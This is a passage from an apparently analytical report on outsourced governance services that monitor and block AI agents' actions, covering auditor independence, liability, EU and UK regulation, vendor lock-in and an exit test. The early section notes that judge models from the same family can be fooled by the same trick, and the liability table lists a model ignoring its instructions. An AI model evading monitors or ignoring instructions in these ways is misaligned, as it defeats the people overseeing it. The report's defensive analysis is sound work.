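An outside auditor can investigate things that the retailer can't, such as who at the provider has access to the signing keys. But the auditor may have reasons to overlook problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. A team that reviews its own work gets 0, and a second team in the same reporting line gets 1. A separate organisation gets 2 if the audited company pays it, and 3 if a third party appoints and pays it and gives it enforceable access. They grade the auditor's technology and evidence on similar scales, and the lowest grade is the overall grade. A regulator's auditor who relied on an agent's own account of its behaviour would therefore get 0 overall.

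A provider that audits its own service knows the system well and can check it often, so its audits are useful for finding faults. But if its employees report a serious fault, the provider may lose customers.

A platform that governs its own agents has a further conflict, because an embarrassing finding could hurt sales of the agent as well as the checking service. Sending those agents through the same checks as customers' agents, as Oswal and Cadeddu's company does, doesn't remove this conflict. There is a technical problem too. If the agent and the judge model come from the same model family, the same trick may fool both. Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If the errors of $n$ reviewers have a correlation of $\rho$, the reviewers are worth only

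$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges rated text instead of auditing agents, so the number is only a rough guide.

A separate auditor is better, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Audits often sold for less than it cost to take the readings, so some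 auditors probably never took them.

The experiment covered 473 factories. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other experts recheck a random sample of readings without warning. In the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories then polluted less. Auditors who worked for both groups reported more truthfully under the new system, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

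The researchers made all these changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Software audits may also differ from pollution audits, but a provider that chooses its own auditor can likewise replace one that finds problems. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in credit ratings. Two agencies rated the same companies, and one of them was paid by those companies. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

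A separate firm can also fail to do the work. TIME's *Trump Media's Accounting Firm Charged With Massive Fraud* reports that US regulators accused the accounting firm BF Borgers of fabricating audit documents, in a case that affected more than 1,500 company filings. They said the firm had sometimes copied an earlier audit and changed only the dates. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million to settle the charges.

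IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's claim that Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, fabricated evidence for security certificates and sent customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve rejects the accusations. According to American Bazaar, it says that it does not issue compliance reports, that customers can choose their own auditors and that the alleged fake evidence consists of templates.

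Independent audits of AI systems are still uncommon, at least in the research literature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI system audits, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66% were only concepts or proposals.

The retailer can't create a central fund alone, but a group of tenants could jointly choose and pay an auditor. If the provider insists on choosing the auditor, the retailer should ask what else that auditor sells to the provider. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards from finance, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on other paid work and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. The retailer can also copy the surprise rechecks by rerunning a random sample of the decisions the auditor approved.

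### Contesting a wrong block

People harmed by a wrong block may not know that a governance service exists. If the service blocks the email to the repair firm, the customer waits for a repair that nobody has booked. The retailer should tell customers when a block delays their case and give them a reference number and a person to contact. That person should work for the retailer, since the customer has no contract with the provider.

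Gaurav and colleagues wanted users to be able to request a human review but didn't describe how it would work. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) offers a more detailed but untested design. The design specifies where a person can submit a challenge, preserves conflicting records, and names who decides if the parties can't agree. A correction goes into the log as a new entry that refers to the old one, so the provider can't quietly remove its mistake.

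The retailer needs to keep a copy of every blocked email for as long as someone may contest the decision to block it. The provider may have only a fingerprint of the email, and the mail server never received it, so the reviewer can't replay the decision without the retailer's copy.

An employee authorized to release the email should review it first, so the customer doesn't have to wait for a full investigation. The replay can then show what went wrong. If the service misapplied the rule, the provider has to fix its software. If someone removed the repair firm from the approved list by mistake, the retailer has to correct the list. If the service applied the rule correctly to correct facts, the rule may be too broad, and the people who wrote it should reconsider it.

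The reviewer has to use the facts from the time of the block. Suppose someone removed the firm from the list on Monday and restored it on Tuesday. A reviewer who looked only at Tuesday's list would wrongly blame the service for Monday's block. Once the reviewer finds the cause, the retailer should search the log for other blocks under the same rule and list, because most affected customers won't have complained.

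The retailer may also need to challenge the provider, for example over a faulty shared rule that stopped its delivery emails for a day. The contract should name an outside person or body to decide such disputes and give them access to both companies' records. It should also set a rule for missing records. A sensible default is to decide against the company responsible for keeping the record, since otherwise a company could benefit from losing its own log.

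## Assigning responsibility and keeping the freedom to leave

If an email goes out that shouldn't have, customers and regulators will usually hold the retailer responsible, even if the governance provider made the mistake. The contract between the two companies largely determines which of them pays, and the retailer will struggle to get fair terms if the provider knows the retailer can't leave.

### Who answers for a forbidden email

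Suppose the support agent sends a customer's address to a firm that should never have received it. The retailer's options depend on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the retailer can reasonably demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff put the wrong firm on the approved list | The retailer | Nothing, because the service applied the rule correctly |
| The service misread a correct list | The governance provider | A corrected service and compensation under the contract |
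| The email took a route that nobody had connected to the service | Usually the retailer | Compensation only if the provider had promised to cover that route |
| The provider loosened a shared rule without notice | The governance provider | Compensation, and control over future changes |
| The model ignored its instructions, and no rule covered the action | Mostly the retailer | An explanation from the model's developer, and more if it hid a known fault |

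The customer dealt only with the retailer, so she will probably complain to the retailer in all five cases. Whether she could also claim damages from the developer or the governance provider depends on national law. Good records help establish which row applies, but they don't determine who pays. Li and Xia point out that even an authentic, unaltered record doesn't determine its own legal effect, which depends on the law, the contract or whoever decides the dispute.

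Wang (2026) notes in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that a company can outsource infrastructure, monitoring and even the writing of rules, and still have to explain an incident to a regulator or a customer. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

### What the EU AI Act leaves with the deployer

The EU's AI Act gives deployers most of their duties only when they use *high-risk* systems. The retailer's repair agent probably isn't one, but an agent that screened job applicants normally would be. (In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, so a governance provider isn't automatically a "provider" in that sense.)

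The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Nothing in it passes them to a governance provider when the deployer hires one.

Deployers must assign *human oversight* to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An automated block doesn't meet this duty by itself. Deployers may organise their own resources, so a governance provider's staff could perhaps do some of the review, but they would need real authority to intervene. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart is not enough evidence of oversight. A deployer should be able to say who reviews a case, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and where the case goes next.

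*Monitoring* includes acting on what the deployer finds. If the deployer has reason to believe that normal use of the system creates a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. The governance provider may notice such a problem first. If it passed on the details as slowly as Mixpanel did with OpenAI, the deployer could remain unaware of an incident it should report. The contract should therefore set a deadline, in hours, for the provider to notify the deployer.

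A deployer must keep the AI system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that those logs are under its control. This wording leaves some doubt about whether the rule covers logs stored only on a governance provider's servers, and whether the service's verdicts count as the AI system's own logs. A deployer can avoid both questions by keeping its own copy of the logs and verdicts, which it needs anyway in case the provider deletes its records when the contract ends.

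These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026, the start date older articles often give. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those connected to regulated products, such as medical devices.

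A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that keeps replacing its agent's model and tools may lose this exemption. The delay also doesn't affect data-protection law, which already applies to an email that leaks a customer's address.

A company that builds its own high-risk agent counts as the system's provider, so it needs a written agreement with any supplier whose tools or services it uses in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply. This requirement could well cover a governance service, and the amendment adds fines for breaching it. Suppliers that offer free, open-source tools to the public are exempt.

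### Stricter rules for banks and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (available on EUR-Lex) sets stricter outsourcing rules for financial companies. It covers outside technology services in general, so it would almost certainly apply to a governance service used by the bank with the advisory and trading agents.

The bank remains fully responsible for its legal obligations, whatever it outsources. It must keep a register of its technology contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs a tested plan for moving the service and its data to another provider, or bringing them in house, without disrupting its business. The contract must include a transition period in which the old provider keeps providing the service, and must give the bank and its regulator the right to inspect the provider.

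Before signing, the bank has to consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that company for other critical services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer agent controls as well as cloud computing. A bank that gets both from one of them becomes more dependent on it, even if the controls work well.

Suppliers that much of the financial sector depends on get additional supervision. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU authorities identified these *critical* suppliers by collecting financial companies' registers, then assessing each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that the first list had 19 suppliers, including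 Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

The authority that oversees a critical supplier can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations, for example about contract terms that could create a single point of failure. If the supplier withholds information or resists an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover a day for up to six months. These daily fines don't apply to a supplier that cooperates with the investigation but declines to follow a recommendation.

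The UK has a similar regime. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four suppliers, which belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. The rules had existed since January 2025, but Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) says these suppliers must submit annual self-assessments and predicts more designations.

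Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* stresses that the regulators have not endorsed the designated companies and oversee only their services to the financial sector. Banks remain responsible for managing their suppliers, according to A-Team Insight's *What “Good” Looks Like Under New UK CTP Rules* (2025).

Regulators single out shared suppliers because a bank can't judge from its own contracts the risk of many banks relying on the same one. If one bank's governance provider fails, customers can use other banks, and the affected bank can move to another provider. If most banks use the same provider, a fault can stop many of their agents at once. Their exit plans may also fail together, because every plan assumes that the same few alternatives will have room for a new customer. Combining the banks' registers can reveal this problem before an outage.

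A governance provider with a handful of customers would probably not count as critical under either regime. The market still has dozens of vendors, but it could become concentrated fairly quickly if most companies use the checks built into their cloud service.

### Who should have the final say

These laws assign duties, but they don't fully settle who should make the final decision about what an agent does. On one view, the developers of the most capable models should have special authority because they can detect dangerous capabilities first. Wang's main example is Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues for testing and auditing such models and for blocking or reversing the release of any that don't meet safety standards. The example doesn't fit this view perfectly, since testing and auditing would also constrain the developers.

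Wang would have developers (or other upstream authorities) decide whether to release a dangerous capability and who gets access to it. Deployers would decide whether a particular business action goes ahead, because they know the circumstances and bear the consequences. An action that involves both kinds of risk would need approval at both levels. The developer of the retailer's model can't know whether Northside Repairs is an approved firm, and the retailer can't test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

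One objection is that deployers vary a lot in competence, so leaving decisions to them protects people unevenly. Wang replies that developers can set minimum safeguards, but that a uniform rule can't determine whether a particular bank's transfer has the right approvals. This reply is convincing for ordinary business decisions. The argument that deployers bear the consequences is weaker, because a customer whose address leaks may suffer more than the retailer does. The law therefore has to protect people outside the company too.

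Wang also acknowledges being closer to one implementation of the deployer-centred approach than to most alternatives, which could bias the comparison.

This division leaves little independent authority for an outside governance provider, which has neither the developer's knowledge of the model nor the deployer's knowledge of the business. It fits best as a contractor that applies the deployer's rules and warns about bad ones.

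Governments may want governance providers to help enforce public rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses proposals for cloud companies to keep records, verify compliance and enforce rules on behalf of regulators. Ansari rates 20 technical mechanisms and finds that 15 already have a commercial basis, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys AI itself. A governance provider could do similar work, since it already stops actions and logs them. However, it would then be enforcing public rules against its own paying customers, who might move to a more lenient provider unless the same rules applied everywhere.

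### When standard rules conflict with other rules

A provider that serves many companies will want one standard set of rules. This causes few problems when a company or country wants stricter rules, because the service can add prohibitions. Conflicts are harder to resolve when a standard rule forbids something that the company wants or the law requires.

Suppose a washing machine turns out to be a fire hazard, and the law requires the retailer to warn every owner immediately. A standard rule against mass emails could block the warning. In a system like AWS's, where one prohibition overrides any number of permissions, someone would have to change or switch off the standard rule, because adding a rule that allows the emails wouldn't override it.

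Applicable law should come first, then the deployer's rules, then the provider's standard rules. The retailer should be able to switch off any standard rule, with a record of who did it and why. If doing what the retailer wants would break the provider's own legal duties, the provider should be able to refuse, but it should name the law, give as much notice as it can and let the retailer end the contract without a penalty.

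When two countries' laws differ, the retailer could use a separate set of rules for each country, but this works only if each action clearly falls under one country's law. If an email falls under two incompatible laws, the retailer needs a lawyer, and the service should hold the email until someone has made a decision.

### How dependence builds up

A retailer that formally has final authority can still lose much of it if leaving the service becomes too expensive. Using the service makes the retailer dependent on it in several ways over time.

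*Rules in a private format* are the easiest to notice. Rewriting "approved firms only" takes minutes, but after two years the retailer may have 80 rules, many with exceptions added after incidents, and staff would have to translate and test each one. Even plain-English rules for a judge model may be harder to move than they look, because another provider's model may interpret them differently.

Trust scores are hard to transfer between providers because they depend on the formula used, and even the GaaS paper contains two inconsistent formulas. A new provider would need the raw record of actions and violations to calculate its own score. Without that record, each agent would start afresh, regardless of its past behavior.

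*Histories* matter for rules about sequences of actions. If the new service has no record that an agent has read restricted data, it may let the agent email that data outside. This problem is probably easier to solve, because *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes the shared state as a small set of tags and counters. The old provider could export these in seconds, but both providers would have to agree on what each tag means.

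*Integrations* add to the work of leaving with every tool, approval screen and alert connected to the service. A provider that also issues the agents' credentials is particularly hard to leave, because every agent needs new ones.

*Lost skill* is the slowest problem to develop and possibly the hardest to reverse. Morley and colleagues' warning about external review applies here, because employees who never write or test rules may stop understanding them. The retailer could then export all 80 rules and still not know which exceptions it needs.

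All this gives the provider bargaining power. Suppose the retailer pays $100 a month, and switching providers would take 150 hours of work at $100 an hour, costing $15,000. The provider could raise its price to about $500 a month, and switching to a rival that charges $100 would still take about three years to pay off.

### What the remedies cost

An open policy format can reduce the work of translating policies. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, uses a portable file that lists which policies to check and when. The specification defines eight points where checks can run, including before and after each model or tool call, and four possible verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. In Microsoft's example, the same file stops an email agent from writing to an outside recipient whether the surrounding program is in Python or Node.

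Both versions in the example use the same core engine, so the example doesn't show that another provider's engine would reach the same verdict. The file also doesn't contain the agent's history, so the software running the agent has to supply any earlier tool calls, approvals and sensitivity labels that a rule needs.

The format is free to use under an open-source licence, but Microsoft's example uses a beta version, 0.3.1. The main drawbacks are the engineering work to supply the history, updates when the format changes, and the loss of any features that exist only in a provider's own language. For the retailer's simple rules, the format seems worth these drawbacks.

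Exportable records cost little to store. If each email takes 50 kilobytes, a year of the retailer's 10,000 monthly emails fills about 6 gigabytes. Protecting another copy of customers' personal details costs more. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests separating the verdicts and other governance data, which auditors can read, from the content of each action, which only people investigating an incident can open.

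A second provider would let the retailer switch if it needed to, but that provider also needs access to the retailer's data, and staff have to keep two sets of rules consistent. At one cent per check, having the second provider check every email too would cost another $100 a month. A standby that checks a random 5% would cost only $5, but staff would still have to maintain its rules. The standby is probably worthwhile for the bank, but too much work for a retailer with one agent.

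Contract terms can cover problems that technology can't. The retailer isn't subject to the EU's financial rules, but it can borrow from their list of required terms. These include notice of changes that could seriously affect the service, the return of data if the provider goes bankrupt, and help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price fixed in advance. The retailer should also add a deadline for reporting incidents and a transition period after either side ends the contract.

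Such terms take time and legal fees to negotiate, and small customers may not get them. Even financial companies often struggle to get tailored terms or use the audit rights they have, according to the recitals reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The contract may also limit compensation. If it caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, a retailer that pays one cent per email could recover at most $1,200 for a serious leak. The provider will probably charge more for a higher cap.

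Designs without a central platform try to avoid depending on any one provider. Li and Xia propose an *evidence envelope* for actions that cross from one organisation to another. A fixed description identifies the task and the parties, and each party adds signed statements about what it authorised, decided or did. The recipient checks these statements under its own policy and can reject a party it doesn't trust.

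Suppose the retailer's agent books a repair and the repair firm wants to know whether the retailer authorised it. The envelope could contain the retailer's authorisation, the service's verdict and the repair firm's own record of the request, so no single company would have to control all the evidence. The statements could still be false or incomplete, even with valid signatures.

Li and Xia recommend shared evidence only when a claim depends on more than one organisation, someone has to check it without relying entirely on the party that made it, and it must remain checkable after a failure or dispute. The retailer's approved list alone doesn't meet the first condition, so the retailer can check it without an envelope. For a cross-company booking, the parties would have to agree on formats, trusted signers and a way to settle disputes, which is a lot of work for a design with no prototype.

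The LOKA protocol, proposed in 2025, would give agents decentralised identities and use a consensus process to apply shared ethical principles. This might help unrelated agents cooperate, but the retailer doesn't need other companies' agents to agree on who may repair its customers' washing machines. Requiring agreement can also sharply cut a system's capacity, as it did in the SAGA tests.

### An exit test

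The retailer can find out how hard it would be to leave by moving one agent on a trial basis. It should choose a recent month without rule changes and work through these steps:

1. Export the rules, the approved list, the agent's history and the provider's log. Get the original emails from the retailer's own archive, since the provider may have only fingerprints.
2. Set up another decision point, such as an open-source engine on the retailer's own server or a rival provider's service. Translate the rules and record how many hours this takes.
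3. Replay the month's actions in order, without letting the test send any emails. Use the approved list as it stood at the time of each action.
4. Compare each new verdict with the old one, and have staff investigate the differences.
5. Run the agent through the new decision point for a day, with staff watching.

For 10,000 emails, the comparison might look like this:

| | New decision point allows | New decision point blocks |
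| --- | --- | --- |
| Old service allowed | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old service blocked | 8 | 92 |

The verdicts differ for 38 emails, so the two services agree on 99.6%. This is weak evidence that the new service works as well as the old one, because a decision point that allowed everything would have agreed with the old service on 99%. The retailer should therefore count each kind of difference separately. The eight newly allowed emails are the most urgent, because the new rules may have lost a protection. The 30 newly blocked ones may be false alarms or violations that the old service missed.

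Staff could review all 38 in little more than an hour, at two minutes each. They should be able to trace every difference to a cause, such as a translation mistake or missing history, if the rules are fixed, but some differences may be due to chance if the service uses a judge model. Running the same emails through the old service again would show how often its verdicts change.

Some rules may not have blocked anything that month, so agreement on them proves little. The retailer should add at least one deliberate violation of each rule. It also needs the live day, because replaying old emails doesn't test credentials, alerts, approval screens or speed.

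The retailer should repeat the test before each contract renewal and compare the time it takes with the notice period. If moving one agent takes ten weeks and the provider can end the service with 30 days' notice, the retailer needs a longer notice period or a small set of essential rules that it can run itself until the move is finished.
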